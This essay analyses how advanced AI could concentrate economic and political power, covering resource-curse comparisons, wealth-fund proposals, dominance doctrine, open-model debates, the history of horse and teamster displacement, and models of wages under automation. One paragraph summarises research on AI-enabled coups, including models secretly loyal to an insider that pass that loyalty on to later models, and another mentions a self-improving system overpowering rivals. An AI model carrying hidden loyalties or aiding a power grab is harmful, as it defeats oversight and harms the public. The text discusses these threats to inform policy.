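Norway is a counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept the counterexample and cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already quite democratic avoided the damage. This is encouraging for today's democracies, whose institutions would already be in place when the AI revenue arrived. But Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, so it has never had to manage without working taxpayers.

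Citizens would also keep the vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Workers are also more willing to pay because they expect to retire one day. Drago and Laine think competition between countries would weaken this protection, because a country that spent its AI taxes on a basic income could fall behind one that spent them on more AI. Countries already face some of this pressure and still fund welfare states, though they get healthier and better-educated workers in return.

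Oman and Equatorial Guinea provide a more careful comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. Resource income alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove that threat. This is a good reason to worry about dictatorships, but a weaker one to worry about democracies.

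On LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, a commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The authors answered with the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl's theory that the source of a government's revenue shapes its institutions. The objection seems fair for that pair, but it is much weaker against the comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Another commenter thought economic effects would be too slow to matter much, and that people were more likely to lose power through coups, propaganda and lobbying. The authors replied that coups and lobbying become easier once the economy no longer needs people.

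### Proposals for sharing the gains

Altman has worried about this for years, and wrote in *Three Observations* that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". His proposed remedy, in *Moore's Law for Everything*, was an American Equity Fund, financed by a tax on land and an annual tax on large companies of 2.5% of their market value. Companies could pay in shares, and every adult citizen would receive a distribution. If companies did pay in shares and nobody sold any, the public would own about 40% of each company after 20 years, since the original owners would keep 0.975²⁰, or about 60%.

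GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022) records a seminar in which Altman defended the idea against questions from economists. William Gale, a tax specialist at the Brookings Institution, liked the aim and agreed that income tax was the wrong tool because it falls mostly on labour. But he warned that wealth taxes are hard to administer and that people would move their money into untaxed things such as gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that yachts don't compound in value, and that a company's share price makes its value easy to measure. But privately held companies have no share price. Altman also expected at least one country to invite companies to move there and avoid the tax. Gale thought this was solvable, because the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income.

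The economist Daniel Susskind said that people support one another partly because they see everyone contributing, and that paying people who don't work could weaken that support, whatever the tax rate. Altman agreed that a basic income was only half the solution. Another participant, Jenny Xiao, asked what would happen to poor countries that had hoped to grow through cheap labour. Altman said the world would eventually need a global solution, but he didn't have one. Gale expected resources to flow towards the United States and Europe in the meantime.

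OpenAI's 2026 proposals leave the same gap. Fortune (2026) describes a public wealth fund, seeded partly by AI companies. It would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to American citizens. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) adds that the 13-page document includes safety nets that start automatically, and that Altman called it a starting point. Critics quoted in a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page dismissed the ideas as cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI would have to help pay for such a fund but might also benefit, because a public that owns shares in AI companies has a reason to want them to prosper.

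Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful for as long as possible, with AI tools that make workers more productive and systems that individual users control. Drago has a commercial interest in this, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, whose privacy-preserving approach to AI he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). The plan would also work only for a time, because he and Laine expect human labour to eventually become uncompetitive in more and more fields. People would then depend on owning and directing AI, which again raises Altman's problem of how everyone comes to own some of it.

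### From a research lead to military dominance

All these proposals assume that a government can still tax AI companies and that no single country rules the rest. According to the dominance doctrine, these conditions will not last. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, even a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses its advantage to design weapons and automate factories until it has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could disarm every rival with little loss to itself. It could then shut down all other AI programmes by force or threat.

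Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that automated researchers could make a decade of progress in AI methods in a year or less, and that a lead of a year or two might then give as great a military advantage as American technology did against Iraq in 1991. He wanted the United States to win the race through tightly secured laboratories and a government-led effort he called "The Project". He has since founded a fund that invests in AI, so he profits if investors share his expectations.

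Drago and Laine object that The Project would give one authority control of both the technology and the economy, with no remedy if its leaders proved corrupt. They compare it with the Soviet Union, where a supposedly temporary concentration of power gave Stalin the means to rule as he did.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a few people could use AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI could replace them. A head of state might fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal only to him. A company insider might hide a secret loyalty in a model, which could pass it on to the models it helps to build. Or a few people might keep the best AI strategists and hackers for themselves. The three researchers recommend that developers train models to refuse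 to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. The first recommendation means that a safe AI must sometimes disobey its owner.

### Could rivals keep up?

If competitors catch up quickly, nobody gains a decisive advantage. Zuckerberg says AI companies copy each other's innovations within months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. But that estimate covers only released models, and a company can keep a stronger one to itself, as OpenAI did with the system behind its Navier–Stokes proof.

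A short lag could also matter more if progress speeds up. If a rival is three months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. So today's close race is weak evidence that a race between self-improving systems would also be close. Drago and Laine expect slower progress because the need for robots and real-world data would hold AI back, so they think several powers will stay in contention.

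Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to dominance. Amadori and colleagues say advanced AI might provide missile defences and cyberattacks on an enemy's ability to retaliate. But these would have to work almost perfectly. A defence that stopped 99% of 1,000 warheads would let ten through, and no government could rehearse the whole attack in advance. Deterrence may therefore hold for longer than the doctrine assumes, although it does not protect against a coup at home, and a country that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to strike early.

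### Zuckerberg's case for wide access

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argues that the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. People's values conflict, he says, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone. He wants billions of people to have their own AI agents, which would keep one another in check. In his view, one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases he deserved to lose, but courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. If only one person had superhuman hacking skill, he could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, they could all repair their systems.

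The lawyer example assumes that everybody's lawyer is equally good. Yet Meta plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could still buy a better lawyer. Wide access would spread power much further than a monopoly would, but not equally.

The hacking example is stronger, because defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses. In biology, one attacker with a new virus could harm millions of people, and people can't be made immune overnight. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely used them, and that governments should control the physical materials. He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases appeared, but a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Drago and Laine share his dislike of centralised control but also want defences built, including checks on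 synthetic DNA orders and wastewater monitoring for new diseases.

Platformer objects that Zuckerberg redefines AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the more worrying question is whether people can control the systems at all. He does discuss control, and concedes that a self-improving system with a fraction of the world's computing hardware might become 100 times as efficient and overpower everyone else combined. His solution is for several laboratories to reach that stage together while most computing power keeps serving people's own goals. But he says any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind, so each would be under pressure to break the arrangement.

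Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, rejects the choice between concentrated and widely shared superintelligence. In Fortune (2026), he called on governments to pause advanced AI development and favour controllable tools instead. Drago and Laine fear that a pause would also concentrate power, because someone would have to enforce it.

Meta would gain from the policies Zuckerberg recommends in his essay, which include fewer limits on training data and no delays to American releases. The same week, it released Muse Glimmer, a model that users can download and alter, though The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* notes that they don't get everything used to make it. Daly's *The Future is for Everyone Meta* calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". Meta's rivals that sell closed models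 have the opposite interest, because customers have less reason to pay for those models if they can download a good one for free.

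## What happened to workers when motor vehicles replaced horses?

People who hold the adaptation vision worry less about who will own AI, because they expect most people to go on earning wages. Their favourite example is the replacement of horses by motor vehicles. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* summarises the usual argument that carriage makers, horse breeders and stable owners disappeared, but oil companies, motels and drive-in theatres created new jobs.

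This story is broadly true, but it combines three questions: whether total employment recovers, whether the people who lost their jobs recover, and how long each recovery takes. Total employment can recover even if those people never do, and either recovery can take longer than a worker can wait.

### How long the change took

Most American horses worked on farms. In 1900, farms and ranges had 18.3 million of the country's 21.2 million horses, according to census figures in *The Horse And His Master Part 2*, an old book reprinted by Chest of Books. Tractors took much longer to replace horses on farms than cars and trucks took to replace them in towns.

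The table combines census figures from USDA's *Horses and Mules* with data from *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023), a study of teamsters. These men drove horse-drawn wagons and were the forerunners of today's truck drivers. The study's teamster counts come from census records and its truck counts from vehicle registrations.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Teamsters | Registered trucks |
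|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.6 million | 408,000 | Very few |
| 1910 | 24.1 million | 422,000 | 10,000 |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 351,000 | Just over 1 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 178,000 | About 3.5 million (1929) |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | – | – |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | – | – |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | – | – |

In 1920 Americans had over eight million cars, but their farms had more horses and mules than ten years earlier. Farms had only about 246,000 tractors that year. By 1954 they had almost 4.7 million tractors, more than their 4.1 million horses and mules, according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

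Tractors worked faster than horses and could halve the cost of certain jobs, but a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually couldn't afford one, according to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959). Some farmers therefore waited to switch, and the decline sped up over time. Farms lost 44% of their horses and mules in the 20 years after 1920, another 46% in the 1940s, and 57% of the remainder by 1958. The economist Wassily Leontief later compared workers with horses, which is unsettling because about half of the animals that left farms in 1956 became food, mostly for dogs and cats.

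### Jobs lost and jobs gained

In towns, some occupations shrank quickly. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of stablehands fell from 63,000 to 19,000, and the number of carriage and cab drivers fell from 35,000 to 10,000. Over the same decade, the number of chauffeurs rose from 46,000 to 285,000, so this new occupation added over three times as many jobs as the two old ones lost.

Carriage making also collapsed. Microsoft's *The Day the Horse Lost Its Job* puts the number of American carriage-building companies at 13,800 in 1890 and 90 in 1920. The carriage and wagon industry employed more than 90,000 people in 1890, but Microsoft gives no employment figure for 1920. Jobs may have fallen less sharply than the number of companies if larger factories had replaced small workshops.

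Cars created work in repair shops, parking garages, filling stations and taxi companies, and more work in steel, rubber, glass and oil. Some of the new jobs were hard to foresee. By 1924 buyers were paying for three quarters of cars in instalments, which helped to build a consumer credit industry. Roadside advertising also grew, because drivers had to take in a sign at 30 miles per hour.

The McKinsey Global Institute, whose figures Microsoft quotes, estimated that between 1910 and 1950 the car created 7.5 million American jobs and destroyed 623,000, a net gain of 6.9 million, or 11% of the 1950 workforce. This is good evidence that the new industries were far larger than the old ones. It doesn't mean that the country would have had 6.9 million fewer jobs without cars, since many of those workers would have found other work. The total also covers 40 years, long enough for a 30-year-old stablehand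 to reach 70, so it doesn't show how workers who lost their jobs fared in the meantime.

As horses disappeared, farmers across the country also lost demand for the hay and grain they had grown to feed them. Microsoft writes that this contributed to a farm depression in the 1920s. The Census Bureau published a separate study, *1930 Census of Agriculture: The Farm Horse*, and in 1933 it described the switch from horses to cars as one of the main causes of the country's economic troubles. That probably overstates the switch's role in the Great Depression, but McKinsey's count of jobs destroyed may well leave out such indirect losses.

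### A model of workers who see the truck coming

Teamsters had plenty of warning. Thomas Edison said in 1895 that it was "only a question of time" before motors drove the carriages and trucks of every large city, and the first commercial truck was sold in 1897. But nobody knew when trucks would become worth buying. As late as 1913, a writer in Scientific American calculated that horses could haul a load further for a dollar than a petrol truck of the same size.

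Cavounidis and colleagues built a model of an occupation in this position. Each person works for two periods, one young and one old, and chooses an occupation when young. The more people choose the same occupation, the less it pays. A young person takes the job if

(w₁ − θ) + δ(E[w₂] − θ) > 0

Here w₁ is the wage now and E[w₂] is the wage the person expects, on average, in the next period. θ is the lowest wage at which they would do this work rather than something else, and δ is how much they value future money compared with money today.

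Suppose, for illustration, that someone's θ is 100 and they value future money as much as present money. Everyone thinks there is a 50% chance that trucks will arrive by the next period and cut the wage to 60. If the job pays 100 until then, this person expects to earn 180 over both periods but needs 200, so they choose another occupation. As others do the same, teamsters become scarce and their wage rises. Once it reaches about 113, the person is willing to join. Cavounidis and colleagues call the extra 13 an "obsolescence rent". It compensates people for entering a trade that may soon pay much less.

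Older workers risk less, because someone with one period left who sees that trucks still haven't arrived can earn 113 and then retire. So when the researchers let some people change jobs in their second period, the workforce gets older before the trucks come. If everybody could change jobs freely, nobody would fear being stuck, so there would be no rent.

| Stage | Wages | Employment | Age of workforce |
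|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects the innovation | Normal | Highest | Young and old equally |
| People expect it but don't know when | Highest | Lower | Older |
| It has just arrived | Lowest | Falling | Older still, possibly |
| Long afterwards | Low | Lowest | Young and old equally |

A rising wage can therefore be a bad sign for an occupation. It may mean that employers want more workers, or that young people are avoiding the job because they don't expect it to last.

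### What the records show

Cavounidis and colleagues tested these predictions on complete US census records from 1880 to 1930. They matched individual men from one census to the next, starting in 1900, to see who became a teamster and who stopped. For wages they used government records of union pay in Boston, Chicago, New York, St. Louis and San Francisco from 1913 to 1931. They think that teamsters began to expect the truck around 1910 and that it arrived in earnest around 1919, after trucks had proved useful in the First World War and the army's surplus had flooded the civilian market.

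The changes by age fit the model best. Men who were 20 in 1910 were about a third less likely to become teamsters over the next decade than 20-year-olds had been in the decade before. Teamsters of that age stayed in the trade at about 80% of the earlier rate. But the oldest men were more likely than before both to enter the trade and to remain in it. In a 2024 revision of *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues add that the share of the very oldest working men who drove teams rose between 1910 and 1920. A simpler theory, that older workers stay because their skills are useless elsewhere, doesn't explain why other older men joined.

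The evidence on employment is more mixed. By the researchers' count, the number of teamsters fell by 17% in the 1910s and 49% in the 1920s. An older official count, which classified some delivery workers differently, shows a fall of only 5% in the 1910s and 73% in the 1920s. Both show the collapse after trucks arrived, but the size of the earlier decline depends heavily on who is classified as a teamster.

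Wages are the weakest part of the case. Compared with pay in similar trades, such as carpentry and house painting, teamsters' pay started to rise in 1917, peaked in 1919, then fell sharply and stayed below its pre-1917 level for the rest of the period. The model predicts this pattern, but the peak was only marginally statistically significant. It also came years after teamsters had supposedly begun to worry, and right after a war that may have increased demand for hauling. Cavounidis and colleagues reply that railway freight tonnage was flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919. This is slight evidence against a wartime increase in demand, because teamsters mostly moved goods within cities, where demand could have changed separately.

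The researchers found that the workforce also aged in dressmaking and hat making, where nearly all the workers were women. The number of workers rose slightly between 1900 and 1910, to 435,000, even as department stores began to sell ready-made clothes. But the share of employed 25-year-old women who worked in these trades fell from 8.6% to 5.0%, while the share among women over 55 hardly changed. The number of workers then fell by almost half in the next decade. In both cases, young people started to avoid the work before most of the jobs disappeared.

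### Where the teamsters went

According to the census, these were the most common new occupations of men who left teamster work for another job between 1920 and 1930.

| New occupation | Aged 26–35 | Aged 56–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck or tractor driver | 13% | 5% |
| Labourer | 15% | 25% |
| Farmer | 9% | 19% |
| Manager, official or business owner | 6% | 8% |

Across all age groups, only about one in ten became a truck or tractor driver. Driving and maintaining an early truck took training, even for a man who already knew the streets and the customers. A writer in 1909 warned that two weeks at the factory would not turn a stablehand into a competent driver. Younger men had more years to benefit from the training.

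Older men more often became labourers or farmers, which were the occupations most teamsters had come from. Farming was also shrinking, and some of these men entered it just as the farm depression began.

### Did the displaced workers recover?

Total employment grew. In the teamster study's census figures, the number of employed men rose from 30.5 million in 1910 to 38.1 million in 1930, while the number of teamsters fell by 244,000. The population also grew, but an economy that added over seven million male workers could absorb that many teamsters. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, write that technological change as a whole has created more jobs than it destroyed over the last two centuries. They add that workers often became unemployed and saw their skills lose value, and that some regions and families may have suffered lasting harm.

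It is much harder to tell how individual teamsters fared. The figures on new occupations cover only men who had found other work by the next census, so they leave out anyone who was unemployed or had retired early. They also don't include earnings. Teamsters had been among the worst-paid workers in the wage records, so becoming a labourer may not have reduced their pay much. But the 56-year-old who took up heavy labouring in the 1920s probably didn't see it as an improvement.

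Drivers in the trade eventually did well. By the 1950s the Teamsters union had organised about 90% of long-haul trucking, according to Phenomenal World (2026). This came a generation after most of the horse teams had gone.

The slow pace of the change probably helped workers more than anything else. A man who was 20 when the first commercial truck was sold was 53 in 1930. Much of the adjustment happened because young men took other jobs instead of going into work with horses, which hurts far less than dismissing people in mid-career. But this only works if workers get a decade or so of warning and can tell which occupations are safe.

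### Spinners and weavers

Workers in the English cotton industry fared much worse, as Knowable Magazine recounts from the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In the 1770s, new machines began to replace people who spun yarn at home. At first, much as an optimist would expect, other work appeared. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, so more weavers were needed to turn it into cloth, and many former spinners took up weaving at home.

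The power loom came about a generation later and could make more cloth than 10 to 20 hand weavers. It was too large for a cottage, and the factories that housed it needed few workers, so this time workers had no neighbouring trade to move into. Average earnings for hand weavers in the cotton industry fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to about 99 pence in 1820. In two Lancashire towns, weaving families lost half their earnings in the five years from 1814.

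These figures aren't adjusted for the cost of living, but prices would have had to fall by nearly 60% to offset the drop from 240 to 99 pence. The power loom may not have caused the whole drop, since former spinners crowding into weaving would have lowered weavers' pay anyway. That makes the precedent more worrying, because the spinners had followed the usual advice for displaced workers by moving to a growing trade that paid about twice as much as factory work, and that trade was mechanised next.

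Workers in the factories earned around 120 pence a week, and their real wages hardly grew between 1806 and 1835. So for about 30 years, neither the displaced workers nor those who operated the new machines gained much from the industry's growth.

David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the time, changed his mind about machinery as he watched this happen. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* accepting that a machine could raise the country's net income and still "render the population redundant". Schneider and Vipond think people in modern debates take too much comfort from simplified histories of this period. They also suspect that mechanisation in this period displaced more workers than any later wave of technology, so the motor vehicle may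 be a mild example of displacement.

Conditions improved partly because workers and their allies forced political change. In August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand reform, and cavalry charged the crowd, killing up to 18. Industrial cities such as Manchester gained seats in Parliament in 1832, and an 1833 law introduced factory inspectors to enforce limits on child labour. In the 1840s Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive. Weavers whose incomes halved after 1814 waited about 30 years for that repeal.

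## Does the precedent apply to machines that do mental work?

When motor vehicles arrived, many of the men who drove horses moved into other jobs, but the horses couldn't. People who hold the adaptation vision compare today's workers with the drivers, while Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel Prize in economics, compared workers with the horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses did in farming before tractors replaced them all.

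He didn't think workers were entirely like horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) he had written that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and that in a democracy they can vote. Voting may get people a share of what the machines produce, but it doesn't give employers a reason to hire them.

His forecast looked wrong for decades. American unemployment was above 10% when he wrote about the problem in 1982, but Conversable Economist (2016), an economics blog, notes that it has fallen to 5.5% or less several times since. It also criticizes Leontief for giving little thought to new industries and the jobs they bring. Both criticisms are fair, but the computers of 1982 could replace people in only a few kinds of work, and people had also predicted the end of the horse several times before it came.

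### Why farmers stopped keeping horses

*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a forum post, describes two of those false alarms. A horse could pull about 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, so some observers of England's canal boom expected transport to need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport led people to move many more goods. Railways then nearly wiped out long-distance coaches. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one in about three years. Passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

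Economists expect workers to be fine because lower costs raise demand and new technology creates new tasks. Both effects also kept horses in work until the combustion engine could do nearly all of their tasks, including the new ones.

A farmer kept a horse only while its work was worth more than its upkeep. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but if the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time to haul another 10 ton-miles. Suppose also that haulage pays 20 cents per ton-mile and the horse's upkeep costs $1.50 a day. The horse then earns the farmer $2 a day and is worth keeping. If competition from trucks and tractors halves the price of haulage, the horse earns only $1 a day, which is 50 cents less than its upkeep. The farmer gets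 rid of it, even though it is still less far behind the tractor at ploughing than at hauling.

Leontief remarked that a farmer couldn't save his horses by feeding them fewer oats. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the switch to tractors but didn't stop it. Horses also needed stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time, and tractors didn't make those cheaper. Workers would have a similar problem if AI made many goods cheap but not housing. There may always be some wage at which employers would hire them, but it may be too low to live on.

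### Tasks lost and tasks gained

The standard explanation of why workers have avoided this fate comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, treats production as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also makes products cheaper, so customers buy more and employers need more of the work that people still do. New tasks also appear in which people have the advantage, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

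In the simplest version, spending is spread evenly across all tasks. The labour share s and the average wage w are then

s = tasks that people do ÷ all tasks

w = s × output ÷ number of workers

Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and AI takes over 10 of those 60. The number of workers stays the same, so their total income rises or falls with the average wage.

| | Before AI | AI saves a lot | AI saves a little | AI saves a little, and people gain new tasks |
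|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks people do, out of 100 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Output | 100 | 130 | 105 | 105 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 65 | 52.5 | 63 |

AI takes over the same ten tasks in the second and third columns, but wages rise by 8% in the second and fall by 12.5% in the third. Wages rise only if output grows by more than 20%. Mediocre automation is worse for workers than brilliant automation because it displaces as many people but hardly lowers costs. In the last column, ten new tasks for people replace ten old ones that machines did, which more than makes up for the loss.

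Before the current wave of AI, new tasks were already failing to create work as fast as automation displaced it. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slower American employment growth to slower productivity growth, weaker job creation from new tasks, and faster displacement by automation, especially in manufacturing.

The effect on workers also depends on which of a job's tasks are automated. David Autor and Neil Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), found that wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation removed the easy tasks, because fewer people were qualified for what remained. Where it removed the expert tasks, wages fell and employment rose. Satellite navigation illustrates the second case, since drivers no longer have to memorise a city's streets and therefore compete with many more people. The number of jobs alone can therefore be a misleading measure of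 how workers are doing.

The model's optimistic outcome depends on the new tasks going to people, which may not always happen. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, has to decide what output is wanted, draft a request, read the result and judge whether to try again. People could do all of this long before the job existed. A machine that could do each step, and keep track of the whole, could take the job as soon as the job existed. Tractors and cars could not do the new jobs they helped to create. Cars helped to create the consumer credit industry, for example, but people had to assess the loans.

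### What if AI were better at everything?

Some economists think people could keep well-paid work even then. Noah Smith (2024) made the best-known version of this argument and reposted it with clarifications in 2026 as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* on Noahpinion. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each does what it is best at relative to its other options, even if one is better at everything.

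In Smith's example, an AI using a fixed amount of computing power, or compute, can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour's appointment or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Suppose she can't do any engineering. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and she sees the patient, the total is $2,200. So it makes sense to employ her, even though the AI is five times better at her job.

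The argument from comparative advantage is that people will still have work because compute is scarce and they don't use any. Econlib makes the same point about radiologists and other professionals, who are limited by time while AI is limited by compute. Steve Newman replies in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold for strong AI. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects more specifically that we can't tell from comparative advantage how many jobs there will be or what they will pay.

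By Smith's own numbers, the AI does the work of five doctors, so a clinic that could use either would pay a doctor at most a fifth of what the compute costs. A doctor could earn up to $200 an hour if the compute costs $1,000 an hour, but at most $10 if it costs $50.

Smith answers that compute will never become cheap in the relevant sense, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society will bid up the price of AI's most valuable uses. That is right if supply can't keep pace with demand. But if companies can build the same compute for $50, they will keep building it until the price falls towards $50. Smith's better argument is that chips are hard to make. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

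He also accepts that the argument fails if AI competes with people for energy and land. He thinks horses lost out this way because people found more profitable uses for city land and for the time they had spent caring for horses. In the 2026 version he stresses that good jobs are possible but not guaranteed. He wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need, so his optimism, like Leontief's, depends partly on politics.

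Two other arguments for human work don't depend on AI being scarce. One is that production often has bottlenecks. Suppose a software project takes eight hours of writing code and two hours of checking it, and AI starts doing the writing for almost nothing. The same staff can then finish five times as many projects by spending all their time on checking. The arithmetic is the same as in the drug trials, but here people are the slow step and can charge more for their work. Their pay probably won't rise fivefold, because the price of software would fall, and they lose the advantage when AI learns to check the code.

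The other argument is that customers may want a person to do the work. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic" to describe jobs that society chooses to keep human, such as those of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. The number of such jobs is hard to predict. People may well want a human priest but care less about who reads their X-ray. Horses also kept a few jobs of this kind, such as racing and pony rides, but far too few to employ all the horses that had worked on farms.

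Better tools could also keep people competitive. The discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history* includes a simple model in which investors can buy equipment for people to use or machines that work alone. With a conventional labour share of two thirds,

wage growth = 1.5 × growth in the productivity of people with tools − 0.5 × growth in the productivity of autonomous machines

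So tools for people have to improve at least a third as fast as autonomous machines to keep wages from falling. If tools improved by 1.5% a year and autonomous machines by 10%, wages would fall by 2.75% a year and halve in about 25 years. The model is only a sketch, but it gives some support to Drago and Laine's wish for AI that makes workers more productive.

### When computing costs set the wage

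Restrepo (2025) later examined what happens once AI can do every task. *We Won't be Missed* assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which may include hospitality, crafts and live performance, can stay the same size without limiting the rest of the economy. He shows that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

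Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. If AI did half of the bottleneck tasks and people did the other half, only the AI's half would grow with the supply of compute, so extra compute would soon be worth more in the human half. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's theory of trade never required both countries to specialise. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

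The wage of somebody with skill S then becomes

wage = A × CEU(S)

Here A is the value of what one unit of compute can produce. CEU(S), or "compute-equivalent units", is the amount of compute AI needs to match that person in the most demanding task they do. Suppose AI needs 20 units to match an accountant for an hour, and each unit produces $2. The accountant is worth $40 an hour, because employing her frees 20 units for other uses. In supplementary work that AI doesn't do, people earn less than this formula gives, since otherwise AI would take over that work too.

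If AI learns to do the accountant's work with one unit of compute while every other task needs as much as before, her wage falls to $2. But if every task needs only a twentieth as much compute, each unit produces 20 times as much and her wage stays at $40. So a worker's wage is most at risk when AI improves faster at her job than at everything else.

Restrepo also proves that if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Otherwise workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to and earn their old wages. The proof fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI companies also want, which is the same weakness as in Smith's argument. It also covers only total wages, so some workers can still lose.

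The labour share nevertheless falls to zero, because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't grow with it. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers could do about 10²¹. At those rates, eight billion brains would be at least 80,000 times as powerful as all the computers. If compute doubled every year, computers would catch up in 16 to 23 years. This is a rough guide at best, since AI may need much more or much less computation than a brain for the same work.

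The transition could be gradual or abrupt, depending on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, total wages rise throughout and people move gradually from one task to the next. If compute is plentiful but AI lacks the right methods, each breakthrough can suddenly eliminate work. Workers who can do only one kind of task then see their pay drop when AI becomes able to do it, possibly after years of earning a large premium for work that AI could not yet do.

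Fortune (2026) gave a more reassuring account of this work than the paper does. It reported in April that, according to Restrepo, most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper only calls this an "intriguing possibility". Even if it is right, the work's unimportance would protect jobs but not raise their pay.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier conclusion with a similar model. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do harder tasks over time. Capital can do any task that machines are able to do, and only people can do the rest. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage in one holds back the whole economy.

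Suppose there are ten units of capital (machines) and one unit of labour, and each unit does the same amount of work in any task it can do. If more than one eleventh of tasks need people, labour is scarce and earns more per unit than capital. Once the share falls below one eleventh, some workers have to do the same tasks as machines, and every worker's wage falls to what a machine earns.

In one of the cases they graph, the tasks depend on each other strongly. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and output is 1 without automation, their equations become

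output = (Φ⁵/10⁴ + (1 − Φ)⁵)^(−1/4)

wage = ((1 − Φ) × output)⁵

which give these values:

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Nearly 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold while machines take over four fifths of all tasks, then fall back to where they started over the next few steps. Output grows throughout. Someone who lived through the rise would have seen automation raise wages for a very long time and would have had no obvious reason to expect a fall.

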